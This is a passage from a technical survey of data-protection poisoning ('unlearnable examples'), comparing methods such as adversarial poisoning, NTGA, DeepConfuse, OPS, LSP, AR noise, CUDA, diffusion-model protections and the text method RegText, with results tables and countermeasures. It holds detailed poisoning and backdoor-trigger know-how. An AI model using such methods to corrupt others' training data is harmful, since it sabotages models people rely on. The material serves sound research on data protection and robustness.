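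Fowl's group used 250 PGD steps, compared with 20 for Huang's group. Fowl's group also applied random image augmentation while computing the noise, whereas Huang's group describes a plain PGD attack.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used Fowl's code to vary the attack. The table shows some of their results as percentages. "Fooled" is the share of perturbed images that other networks trained on clean data misclassify, averaged over four architectures. Peak accuracy is the highest clean test accuracy a ResNet-18 reached during 100 epochs of training on the perturbed images.

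| Attack | Steps | Fooled | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 17.3 | 83.4 | 61.8 |
| PGD | 100 | 80.3 | 45.0 | 11.6 |
| PGD | 250 | 91.7 | 57.3 | 8.2 |
| PGD with momentum | 10 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 25.3 |
| PGD with momentum | 250 | 38.1 | 70.2 | 12.4 |
| Recolouring, warping and PGD | 100 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Increasing plain PGD from 10 steps to 100 lowers final accuracy by 50 points. Huang et al. used only 20 steps, which is probably the main reason for their negative result. The extra steps probably do not make the noise much larger, since pixel values can reach the limit early, but they let PGD search for a better pattern of the same size. After ten steps, the noise rarely fooled any network except the surrogate, so it probably depended on peculiarities of that network.

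Targeting does not explain the disagreement. Fowl and colleagues list 6.25% for untargeted noise, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute it to class-targeted noise. The latter group's own class-targeted noise, made with 250 steps, gave 8.15%, so both forms work on CIFAR-10 when the attack runs for enough steps.

Some of the results are still puzzling. Ten steps with momentum protect far better than ten without, even though the noise makes other networks misclassify only a third of images. The last attack in the table, which also recolours and warps the image and is not held to the 8/255 limit, causes over 90% of images to be misclassified but gives almost no protection. An attack's strength at test time is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not run a 20-step version or switch the augmentation off, so it is also unclear how much of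 Huang's failure came from the missing augmentation.

The peak column shows a weakness of AP noise that isn't visible in final accuracy. A network trained on the 250-step noise reached 57.3% accuracy at the eighth epoch and then got worse, so a trainer who stopped there would have a model seven times as accurate as the final one. With EM noise, accuracy peaked at about 33% in the same tests. Across all 25 datasets, the faster the training loss fell, the lower the peak was. This suggests that a network needs some time to pick up AP noise and learns a fair amount of real content first. To stop at the right moment, however, the trainer needs clean labelled images to measure accuracy on, because held-out images from the same perturbed collection would carry the same noise and might not reveal the peak.

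Class-wise error-maximising noise had some effect even in Huang's experiments. It stopped a network from learning useful features after about the 15th epoch, but clean accuracy had already peaked at 50% by then. The same patterns were very effective backdoor triggers. Added to only 20% of the training images, they controlled the network's answers about as well as error-minimising noise added to 80%. Huang and colleagues suspect that images with error-maximising noise are hard to classify, so the network focuses more on them and remembers more of the noise.

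### Results on ImageNet and faces

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, class-targeted AP protects data much better than untargeted AP. Fowl and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 1.45% for the class-targeted form and 36.63% for the untargeted form, both with a budget of 8/255.

A likely reason for the gap is that ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The easiest way to raise the loss on a picture of a terrier is to make the surrogate classify it as another breed of terrier. A network that learns to give the second breed the first breed's label still learns a lot about what dogs look like. The untargeted form may also push pictures of one breed towards several different classes, so the pictures under each label do not share one consistent misleading pattern. A fixed permutation avoids both problems if it does not pair similar classes.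 Fowl and colleagues also found the untargeted form unstable, which is another reason to prefer the class-targeted form on large datasets.

Fowl and colleagues also tested AP on face recognition and found that it lowers accuracy on the people whose pictures carry the noise. EM had cut accuracy for protected people to 16% on the same task. Before computing the noise, the protector needs a surrogate model trained to recognise faces, which is a small obstacle for a company but could be a larger one for a private person.

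### The relabelling experiment

To find out what a network learns from these images, Fowl and colleagues changed only their labels, giving each perturbed image the wrong label that the surrogate had assigned to it. A picture of a cat that the surrogate classified as a frog was now labelled "frog", so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person.

A network trained on the relabelled AP images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images, compared with 6% to 8% when the AP images keep their original labels. When the labels were the surrogate's full list of class probabilities instead of a single class, accuracy was 75.69%.

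The noise therefore adds information about another class without destroying the information already in the images or making them impossible to learn from. The added information is useful under that class's label and harmful under the original one. The new network's result probably doesn't come only from copying the surrogate's knowledge through its labels, because the full list of probabilities passes on more of that knowledge than a single class does, yet it gave a slightly worse result.

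Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already offered an explanation for adversarial examples that fits this experiment. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

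It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker may make:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails the second test. It might be a faint texture that people do not notice. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 and a change within the budget can lower it by 0.8. The feature helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can bring its average to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks use non-robust features as readily as ears and tails.

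Ilyas and colleagues tested this by perturbing each CIFAR-10 image towards a target class and giving it that class's label. When they picked the targets at random, a network trained on the result reached 63.3% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. When they used a fixed permutation of the classes, it reached 43.7%. The permutation is the harder test because the visible content is consistently misleading. If every cat is labelled "frog", the network can fit the training data by associating cat shapes with that label, and will then tend to misclassify clean images of cats. Its accuracy was still more than four times the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned real features of the target classes from the perturbations.

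Class-targeted AP uses the same kind of image as this permuted dataset and differs only in the label. Ilyas and colleagues label each image with the class the noise imitates, while Fowl and colleagues keep the class a person sees.

### Why clean cats are misread

A simplified example with only cats and dogs shows how this leads to errors on clean pictures. Suppose that each picture has a visible shape and a faint texture, and that each of these has the value +1 if it is typical of cats and −1 if it is typical of dogs. In clean pictures the two agree. The protector moves cats towards dogs and dogs towards cats, which flips the texture and leaves the shape alone:

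| Picture | Shape | Texture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed cat, in training | +1 | −1 | cat |
| Perturbed dog, in training | −1 | +1 | dog |
| Clean cat, at test time | +1 | +1 | none |

The trainer's network computes a score, a · shape + b · texture, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose training ends with a = 1 and b = −2. A perturbed cat scores 1 + 2 = 3 and a perturbed dog scores −3, so the network classifies every training picture correctly. But a clean cat scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it as a dog. Training has made the network associate cat texture with the label "dog", because every training picture with cat texture had that label.

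The network could also have ended up with a = 2 and b = −1. It would fit the training data equally well, and a clean cat would score +1, which is correct. So AP works only if the network relies on the texture more than on the shape. Judging by the accuracy figures, it usually does. A network that had learned nothing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, and AP leaves accuracy at 6% to 8%. This gap is small, but too large to be chance with 10,000 test images, and it is consistent with the network classifying clean images as particular wrong classes. With Fowl's actual permutation, the pictures that carry cat texture are aeroplanes, so we would expect the network to mistake clean cats for aeroplanes.

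Two further predictions of this explanation hold. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on features that a small change can flip, so it should defeat AP. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a VGG-19 this way on AP images, with a radius of 4/255, and got 85.11% accuracy, about the same as on clean data. The noise works by mismatching texture and label, so it should also do little harm to a network that trains without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns representations by comparing images with altered copies of themselves and with other images. According to studies that Hapuarachchi and Xiong review, neither AP nor EM protects images from it. Zhang and colleagues note that a later method, AAP, redesigns error-maximising noise for this kind of training. Compression, transformer architectures and recovery of the model's weights can also weaken AP.

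Non-robust features also help explain why noise made with one network works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Networks that learn the same non-robust features share the same weaknesses, so a surrogate is useful to a protector who does not know the trainer's architecture.

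Some adversarial examples do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls an example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged such examples, citing perturbations that another researcher had designed not to transfer and from which no network could learn a good classifier. A bug uses up a protector's perturbation budget without protecting the data, because the trainer's network will not have the same blind spot. This may be why ten-step PGD noise protects so badly, but it cannot explain why the recoloured and warped images, which fooled nearly every network, were still useful for training.

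### Earlier methods closer to the two-level problem

AP's protector does not consider what the trainer's network will look like after training. Several earlier methods did, and each used a different way to avoid the heavy computation of backpropagating through a whole training run.

TensorClog (2019) perturbs images so that the gradients that update the network's weights shrink towards zero, and training stalls while the loss is still high. EM also shrinks the gradients, but by making the loss low. When the cross-entropy loss is high, the gradient for the correct class's score is large, so TensorClog's gradients have to vanish further back in the network, on their way to the weights. This vanishing depends more on the particular network than a feature of the data does.

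In DeepConfuse, also from 2019, a second network produces the noise. This generator, h with weights ξ, takes an image x and outputs a perturbation h_ξ(x). Feng, Cai and Zhou, who designed the method, alternate between training a classifier on the perturbed images and changing the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss on clean images. As in the two-level problem, the noise can affect this loss only through the classifier's parameters. A single training step shows the connection:

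θ′ = θ − η ∇θ L(θ; x + h_ξ(x), y)

where η is the learning rate. If ξ changes, the gradient on the right changes, and so does θ′. The protector can then adjust ξ to raise L(θ′; x, y), which is a short-sighted version of the real aim. Once the generator is trained, it can perturb a new image in one pass, with no PGD at all.

Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), from 2021, replaces the trainer's network with a mathematical approximation. It relies on a theoretical result about neural networks with infinitely wide layers, which is that a fixed function of pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training changes them:

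K(x, x′) = average over random θ of ∇θ f(x; θ)ᵀ ∇θ f(x′; θ)

K is large when the gradients for two images point the same way, so that a training step on one also changes the output for the other. If training minimises the squared error, and the network's average output is zero at the start, its average prediction on clean validation images V after training for a time t has an exact formula:

f̄(V) = K(V, D) K(D, D)⁻¹ ( I − e^(−η K(D, D) t) ) Y

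where D is the perturbed training set, Y is its labels and I is the identity matrix. The formula contains the result of training but no training run, so the protector can differentiate it with respect to the pixels in D and raise the validation loss directly by projected gradient ascent. The choice of t sets the stage of training at which the noise should do the most harm. Very wide networks of the same type all behave in much the same way, which is why Yuan and Wu expected the noise to work without knowledge of the trainer's model.

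The formula takes a lot of computation because K(D, D) has an entry for every pair of training images, or 2.5 billion for the whole of CIFAR-10. In the comparison where AP took half an hour, NTGA took 5.2 hours.

Earlier papers disagree about how NTGA compares with AP. Yu found AP more effective, and results from Fu and colleagues put NTGA ahead. Hapuarachchi and Xiong therefore ran their own tests on CIFAR-10, with these clean test accuracies in per cent:

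| Training data | Pretrained ResNet-50, ordinary training | VGG-19, adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 76.56 | 85.11 |
| NTGA | 55.32 | 83.41 |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21 | 84.91 |
| EM | 30.76 | 72.41 |
| Unperturbed | not given | about 85 |

In the ordinary training column, AP is by far the weakest of the four, although in Fowl's own tests it was stronger than EM. The ResNet-50 in this test was pretrained, which may account for much of the difference. A pretrained network may use the useful features it already has to fit the training images before it learns the noise. This would weaken AP the most if its noise is slow to learn, as AP's high peak accuracy suggests. Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that the ranking depends heavily on the dataset and architecture. Since many trainers start from a pretrained network, AP's 6.25% is best read as a result for networks trained from scratch.

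### Checkpoint ensembles and games

Later methods return to surrogates that the protector can train in the ordinary way. Self-ensemble protection (SEP), with its K checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_K from one training run, avoids AP's reliance on a single frozen network. In the simplest version, each PGD step would follow the checkpoints' average gradient:

(1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(θₖ; x′, y)

A pattern that exploits a weakness in one checkpoint contributes little to this average unless the other checkpoints share it. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, the checkpoints behave differently enough to stand in for networks with different architectures. Zhang and colleagues list SEP among the error-minimising methods, but averaging over checkpoints works whether the protector raises or lowers the loss.

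GUE (2024) again uses a learned generator and treats the problem as a game between the generator and a classifier. The classifier is trained to fit the perturbed data, and the generator is trained to make the classifier wrong. This matches the protector's real position fairly well, since the trainer acts after the data has been perturbed. DeepConfuse also trains a generator against a classifier, so GUE differs mainly in how it formulates and solves the game. Zhang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the largest datasets for GUE, whereas AP and NTGA have been scaled to ImageNet.

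### Raising the loss of image generators

Error maximisation has also spread to image generators, where the protector wants to stop a model from producing convincing pictures of a person or imitations of an artist. Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, random noise z is mixed into an image x, and the network has to work out what the noise was:

L(θ; x) = average over t and z of ‖ z − ẑ_θ( √ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) z, t ) ‖²

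Here ẑ_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and t is the timestep. The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the image fades and the noise grows stronger. A trained network generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In a text-to-image model, the estimate also depends on a prompt.

Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak aim to protect pictures from mimicry by adding a perturbation δ that raises this denoising loss. DreamBooth fine-tunes a large text-to-image model on a small set of pictures, for example of one person, so that it can produce new pictures of the same subject. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth raises the version of the loss that includes the prompt, so the fine-tuned model fails to connect the prompt with a good likeness. Both methods have been applied to CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

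Raising the loss on one frozen model may not be enough, because the trainer will then lower that loss by fine-tuning. In *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) therefore alternate between updating the model to lower the denoising loss on the perturbed images and updating δ to raise it. Their method, UDP, fits the max-min formula that AP does not fit.

An improved version, EUDP, concentrates on the timesteps where δ can do the most. The protector can change only the original image, and by timestep t the perturbation has shrunk to √ᾱₜ times its size. If ᾱₜ is 0.25, half of it is left. Timesteps also differ in how much noise the diffusion process adds. EUDP therefore picks each timestep with a probability proportional to

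√ᾱₜ · √(ᾱₜ₋₁ − ᾱₜ)

where the first factor is the surviving share of δ and the second is the amount of noise added at that step.

Zhao and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured the quality of the generated images with the FID, which compares their statistics with those of real images. A higher FID means worse images and so better protection. AdvDM is an earlier method based on adversarial examples.

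| Budget | Unperturbed | Random noise | AdvDM | UDP | EUDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 3.83 | 31.50 | 34.01 | 56.52 | 60.75 |
| 32/255 | 3.83 | 65.13 | 79.91 | 106.71 | 112.67 |

Random noise does surprisingly well in this table. It lowers a classifier's accuracy by only a few points, but a generator learns to reproduce its training images, so grainy images lead it to produce grainy pictures. That raises the FID even when the model has learned everything else correctly. A large part of the protection may therefore come from the generator copying visible noise. The optimisation adds only the difference from the random column, which is about 29 points for EUDP at 16/255 and less than 3 for AdvDM. These budgets are two and four times the usual 8/255, and an artist may not accept that much noise in a published picture.

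The protection was largely confined to the images that carried the noise. When Zhao and colleagues perturbed only two of the ten classes, the FID rose from 8.55 to 58.17 for those two, but only from 4.27 to 7.81 for the other eight. An artist or photographer who added noise to all of their own pictures would be in a similar position to the two protected classes if nobody else's pictures carried it.

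## Shortcut patterns built without a surrogate model

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise both require a surrogate network and many gradient steps. Huang and colleagues' experiment with random class-wise patterns suggested that a protector might need neither, but random patterns are unreliable. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with one set of random patterns added to CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached only 18.45% accuracy but a VGG-19 reached 81.98%. With the patterns at half strength, the ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, the same as on clean data. The methods below replace random patterns with ones that networks of any design learn easily.

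### Why a network learns the pattern first

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is also a clue to their class. The networks learned the colour almost immediately, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Under simplifying assumptions, Li, Gai and Zhang prove that a network first learns the features with the highest explained variance, roughly those that account for most of the variation in the data.

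The networks trained on Colored-MNIST eventually learned to use the digits, but networks trained on protected images mostly keep relying on the pattern. This is probably because the pattern fits every training image, which brings the loss close to zero and leaves little gradient to push the network towards the content. Li, Gai and Zhang also found that small training batches weaken the reliance on shortcuts. This is unlikely to help a trainer enough, since networks in several of the experiments below learned the pattern with ordinary batches of 128 images.

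*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) offers the related explanation that gradient descent tends to find a solution close to where it started. When a ResNet-18 first reached 90% training accuracy, its parameters had moved much less in training on images with an artificial shortcut than in training on clean images. A solution based on image content still exists, since a network trained on clean images classified 99.5% of the altered images correctly. But when Wu and colleagues continued training a clean-trained network on the altered images, it also ended up performing badly on clean data. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because that network started from a solution that already fitted nearly all the altered images.

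### How small changes add up

A change of 8/255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing all of them by this amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same change gives a length of about 12.2.

Suppose a detector multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have the same signs as the perturbation and a total length of 1, the detector's response to the perturbation on CIFAR-10 is 1.74, even though each value contributes less than 0.001. The detector also responds to the photograph underneath, but if the protector chose the signs of the changes at random, most of the photograph's contributions cancel out. The remaining response is typically about 0.25, roughly the usual distance of a pixel value from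 its average. The response to the perturbation is therefore about seven times as large as the response to the photograph. On the bigger image, it is nearly 50 times as large. The picture looks unchanged to a person because people cannot add up thousands of tiny differences with the right signs.

This calculation assumes that the detector and the perturbation line up. Random crops and flips shift the image, so the signs no longer match and the response collapses. The first layer of a convolutional network also looks at small windows, such as 3 × 3 pixels with 27 values. Within such a window, the same change has a length of only 0.16, less than the photograph's own variation. An imperceptible pattern therefore works best if its local structure repeats across the image, so that the network can combine many weak responses. LSP, AR and CUDA all have this structure, while OPS makes one large change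 in a single place.

### LSP: random patches for each class

Yu found that existing perturbations are almost linearly separable, and then tested whether this property alone is enough to protect data. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022) describes the resulting linearly separable perturbations (LSP). For CIFAR-10 the recipe is:

1. Take a cube in 25 dimensions and assign each class a different corner.
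2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each of the point's 25 coordinates into a flat patch of 8 × 8 pixels, arrange the patches in a five-by-five grid, and crop the grid to 32 × 32 pixels.
4. Scale the result to a length of at most √d × 6/255, where d is the number of values in the image, and add it to the image.

The limit is about 1.30 for CIFAR-10, the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 6/255. Zhang and colleagues list LSP as class-wise, but the recipe gives each image its own perturbation. If all images in a class shared one perturbation, a trainer who obtained a single original could subtract it from its protected version to recover the perturbation, then remove that perturbation from the whole class.

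The patches were essential. When each coordinate set only one pixel, networks trained with standard crops and flips still reached high test accuracy. Patches probably work better because one that is eight pixels wide still overlaps most of its old position after a shift of two or three pixels.

With patches, LSP limited a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and 11.0% on the 100-class ImageNet subset. VGG-11 was the least affected network, reaching 28.3% on CIFAR-10. When only one CIFAR-10 class carried the noise, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the other nine. In Huang and colleagues' face recognition test, the model identified people protected by LSP 13.6% of the time, slightly less often than with error-minimising noise (EM). LSP needed no photographs of other people.

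LSP's weak point is its regularity. A trainer can find the pattern with a linear classifier and remove it by orthogonal projection. The flat patches might also be noticeable on a plain background such as sky, although according to the paper they do not affect the usefulness of the images.

### OPS: one pixel per class

The One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) sets one pixel to the same extreme colour in every image of a class. The largest possible change to a single pixel, from black to white, has a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73, which is almost exactly the length of changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

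To choose the pixel, Wu and colleagues try all 1,024 positions with each of eight colours, in which red, green and blue are either fully on or fully off. For each of these 8,192 candidates, they compute the total change D that it would cause in each image of the class, and pick the candidate with the highest score:

score = (average of D) / (variance of D)

A candidate with an average change of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1 scores 15. Another with an average change of 2.0 but a variance of 0.4 scores only 5, because it would stand out in some images and hardly at all in others.

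Wu and colleagues moved the perturbations onto different images to test whether networks classified the images by the perturbation or by the picture. A network trained on OPS images predicted the perturbation's class 72% of the time, compared with 49% for one trained on EM images and about 10% for one trained on clean images. Larger networks also learned the shortcut. Accuracy stayed between 15% and 22% for networks with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, with no clear trend.

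Adversarial training does not help the trainer either. Tao and colleagues proved that it recovers clean accuracy, but only if the original image lies within the trainer's search radius. With a radius of 8/255, the trainer can move the altered pixel by only 3% of its range, while OPS may have moved it by the full range.

However, OPS depends on that one pixel surviving. Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square of the image, often removes it. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, can move or recolour it. To address this, Wu and colleagues added OPS to images that already had EM noise and named the resulting dataset CIFAR-10-S. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18.

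| Training | Unperturbed | EM | OPS | CIFAR-10-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 38.2 | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Cutout | 94.8 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 24.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 51.7 | 71.2 | 39.6 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9 | 36.3 | 79.7 | 33.9 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 46.2 |

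The combination works because the two patterns fail in different circumstances. EM noise covers the whole image, so blanking out a square leaves most of the noise in place, and OPS survives adversarial training. Combining adversarial training with RandAugment weakens both patterns, but the trained model still reaches only 46% accuracy.

Their other response was to change more pixels. With three, accuracy falls to 25.4% under Cutout and 34.7% under RandAugment, but the dots are easier to see. With either response, a trainer could still find an altered pixel by computing how much each pixel varies within a class, since the altered position would not vary. The trainer could then fill it in from its neighbours. Compressing the images before release might make the position harder to find, but it could also damage the shortcut.

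### AR: noise that follows a rule

Autoregressive (AR) noise uses a fixed rule for each class to compute each value from its neighbours. The random starting values differ between images, so no two perturbations are the same. Averaging the images of a class therefore does not reveal the noise, though it might reveal a class-wise pattern.

A small example with two classes shows how a filter can recognise such noise. Suppose the rules for a new value are:

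- cat: (upper-left neighbour) − ½ × (neighbour above) + ½ × (left neighbour)
- dog: ½ × (neighbour above) + ½ × (left neighbour)

The patch below follows the cat rule. The first row and first column are random starting values. The rule gives 2 − ½ × (−2) + ½ × 4 = 5 for the middle value, and the other three follow in the same way.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
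| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Row 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 6 |

To build a detector for a class, take its rule as a filter covering 2 × 2 values and give the lower-right value a weight of −1. The cat filter has weights of 1 and −½ in its top row and ½ and −1 in its bottom row. It computes what the rule predicts and subtracts the actual value, so its response to cat noise is always zero. The dog filter has weights of 0 and ½, then ½ and −1. The two filters respond to the patch as follows:

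| Window | Cat filter | Dog filter |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | −4 |
| Upper right | 0 | 6 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | −6.5 |

A simple network can set negative responses to zero, keep the largest response of each filter and subtract it from 1 to score each class. Cat scores 1 and dog scores −5, so the network identifies the noise correctly. Making the patch ten times fainter would leave the cat filter's response at zero. The weights in each rule add up to 1, so both filters also give zero on areas of uniform colour, and smooth parts of a photograph barely interfere.

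The real method uses windows of 3 × 3 pixels with eight weights, and a separate rule for each colour channel. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, as just described, and it classified 50,000 samples of AR noise without error. The noise was not added to photographs, so this result shows only that the pattern is simple. In a two-dimensional plot, AR noise separates into classes less clearly than EM noise does, which suggests that not every shortcut is linear.

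To find the rules, the protector draws weights at random and discards any rule whose values grow without limit, or whose noise makes the existing filters respond much as they do to noise from earlier rules. The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor. It has to be done only once, since the same rules worked on CIFAR-10, on the house numbers in SVHN and on the larger images in STL-10. But the paper prints the weights, so if a protector reuses them, the trainer has everything needed to build the matching filters.

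AR noise is very effective for its size. With perturbations of length 1, equivalent to about 4.6/255 per value on CIFAR-10, networks trained on AR images reached 11% to 12% accuracy. Using Cutout, CutMix (which pastes a piece of one image into another) or Mixup made no difference. When the perturbations were half as long, accuracy was 14.3% with AR and 48.1% with EM. Nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule gave similar results.

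AR is less effective under the usual limit of 8/255 per value. Some of its values are much larger than the rest, and clipping them would break the autoregressive rule, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shrank the whole pattern until the largest value fitted. Accuracy then rose to 20.5%, or 26.9% with Cutout. Adversarial training weakens AR more. Accuracy was 33.2% at a Euclidean radius of 0.125, 57.1% at 0.25 and 81.3% at 0.5. The last figure is the same as on clean data, although the radius is only half the length of the noise. A faint chequered pattern is also visible on plain backgrounds when inspected closely.

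Someone training a model with a few clean images may get better accuracy by discarding the AR images. A model trained on only a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 75.0% accuracy, and adding the other 95% with AR noise reduced this to 62.7%. The loss shrinks as the clean share grows, and was about three points with 40% clean data.

### CUDA: a different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs each class of images with its own filter instead of adding a pattern to them. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter p_b. The protector then divides the blurred image by its largest value to bring it back into the normal range.

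For CIFAR-10, the filter is 3 × 3 and p_b is 0.3. The eight smaller weights average 0.15 and add up to about 1.2, so a single pixel supplies about 45% of each new value and its neighbours supply the rest. If p_b were 0.1, that pixel would supply about 71% and the image would be noticeably sharper.

Blurring the training images does little harm by itself. When Sadasivan and colleagues used the same filter for all classes, a ResNet-18 still reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images. With a different filter for each class, it reached 18.48%. Blurring the test images too showed that this second network had learned to recognise the blur. Its accuracy was 99.91% when each test image was blurred with its own class's filter, and 2.53% when it was blurred with the next class's filter.

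Their theory gives a second reason why class-wise blur might work. For data consisting of two Gaussian clouds, the ideal boundary between the classes is flat. Blurring each cloud with a different filter makes the ideal boundary curved, and they prove that filters can always be chosen so that this curved boundary is less accurate on clean data. With such filters, even a perfect learner with no preference for simple patterns would do worse.

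Blur changes an image most along its edges, often by more than 8/255, so the search for perturbations in adversarial training may not reach the unblurred image. On CIFAR-10 protected with CUDA, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 gave 44.40% accuracy, and larger radii gave lower accuracy. The highest accuracy for a ResNet-18 in any of the adversarial training tests on this data was 51.19%, while the larger Wide ResNet-34-10 reached 53.02% at 4/255. CUDA also limited DenseNet-121 to 45.95% at 4/255, whereas robust error-minimising noise (REM) had almost no effect on that network.

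The method visibly blurs the images, and the protector cannot reduce the blur much without losing protection. Sadasivan and colleagues designed an attack on their own method, in which the trainer tries to undo the blur by learning class-wise filters. The attack recovered about 78% accuracy at p_b = 0.1, but at most 46% at p_b = 0.3. They concluded that nobody can reverse the blur without the secret filters or some of the original images, and advised owners to delete their originals.

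But the trainer does not need to reverse CUDA's filtering exactly. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, sharpened CUDA images and filtered their frequencies without knowing the secret filters. Networks trained on the processed images were substantially more accurate than adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. Sharpening and frequency filtering are standard image-processing operations, so CUDA's resistance to adversarial training may matter little in practice.

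### Speed, architecture and adversarial training

The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10, using results from their own papers. Accuracy is in per cent, after ordinary training.

| Method | Time to generate | ResNet-18 | Another convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | under 3 seconds | 13.5 | 10.6 (DenseNet-121) | not given |
| OPS | about 30 seconds | 15.6 | 11.5 (DenseNet-121) | 18.2 |
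| AR | short, after an 11-hour search | 11.8 | 14.9 (DenseNet) | 19.7 |
| CUDA | 10.8 seconds | 18.5 | 21.1 (MobileNetV2) | 24.9 |

Exact generation times depend on the machine, and published figures for adversarial poisoning (AP) range from half an hour to about six hours on four graphics cards. Patterns built without a surrogate model are still much faster to generate than those from gradient-based methods. Even on the ImageNet subset, LSP takes under three seconds on one processor core, while EM takes nearly eight hours in the same comparison.

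Speed matters most to a website that has to process new pictures all day. A private person may care more that these methods need no graphics card. LSP and AR also don't need anyone else's images, while OPS needs all the images in a class to choose a pixel.

A pattern made without a surrogate is not tied to any surrogate's architecture. The clearest evidence comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of sliding filters over it. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a transformer reached about 41% accuracy on EM images and on AP images, both made with a ResNet-18, but only 19.7% on AR images. The result surprised them because they had designed AR noise around convolution.

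Building a pattern without a surrogate model is not enough to make it withstand adversarial training. OPS and CUDA withstand it because they change some pixels by far more than the radius within which the trainer searches for adversarial examples. AR fails because its changes are small everywhere. LSP's changes are also small, so Tao and colleagues' proof suggests that LSP should fail too if the radius is as large as the noise.

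Researchers have also applied these ideas to other kinds of data. According to Zhang and colleagues, PosCUDA adapts class-wise filtering to speech recordings, and UMT applies 3D transformations to point clouds.

### Shortcuts in text

A pixel can become 3% brighter without anyone noticing, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so protecting text requires replacing words or adding new ones. An earlier text version of EM uses gradients to search for replacement words that lower the loss. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, object that this search has worked only with small models and a few thousand examples, and that replacing words can lose information.

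Their own method, RegText, adds words without needing a model. It looks for words that are rare but closely associated with one label. In film reviews, "good" has a real connection with positive reviews, while the name of an admired director such as Nolan may simply happen to occur in many of them. RegText ranks each word w for a label y by

log₂ [ p(w, y)ᵏ / ( p(w) p(y) ) ] − λ log₂(1 + F)

where F is the number of times the word occurs. The first part is high if the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. The exponent k stops words that occur only once from dominating the ranking, and the second part lowers the score of common words.

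Take an invented collection of 100,000 words, half of them in positive reviews, with k = 2 and λ = 1:

| Word | Occurrences | In positive reviews | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | 20 | 18 | −16.0 |
| good | 1,000 | 800 | −16.3 |
| a word used once | 1 | 1 | −16.6 |
| movie | 2,000 | 1,000 | −17.6 |

RegText inserts the top-ranked words at random positions in each review that is long enough. The published pseudocode does not specify whether the inserted words must belong to the review's own label. Words inserted regardless of label could not act as a shortcut, because they would not help a model predict the label.

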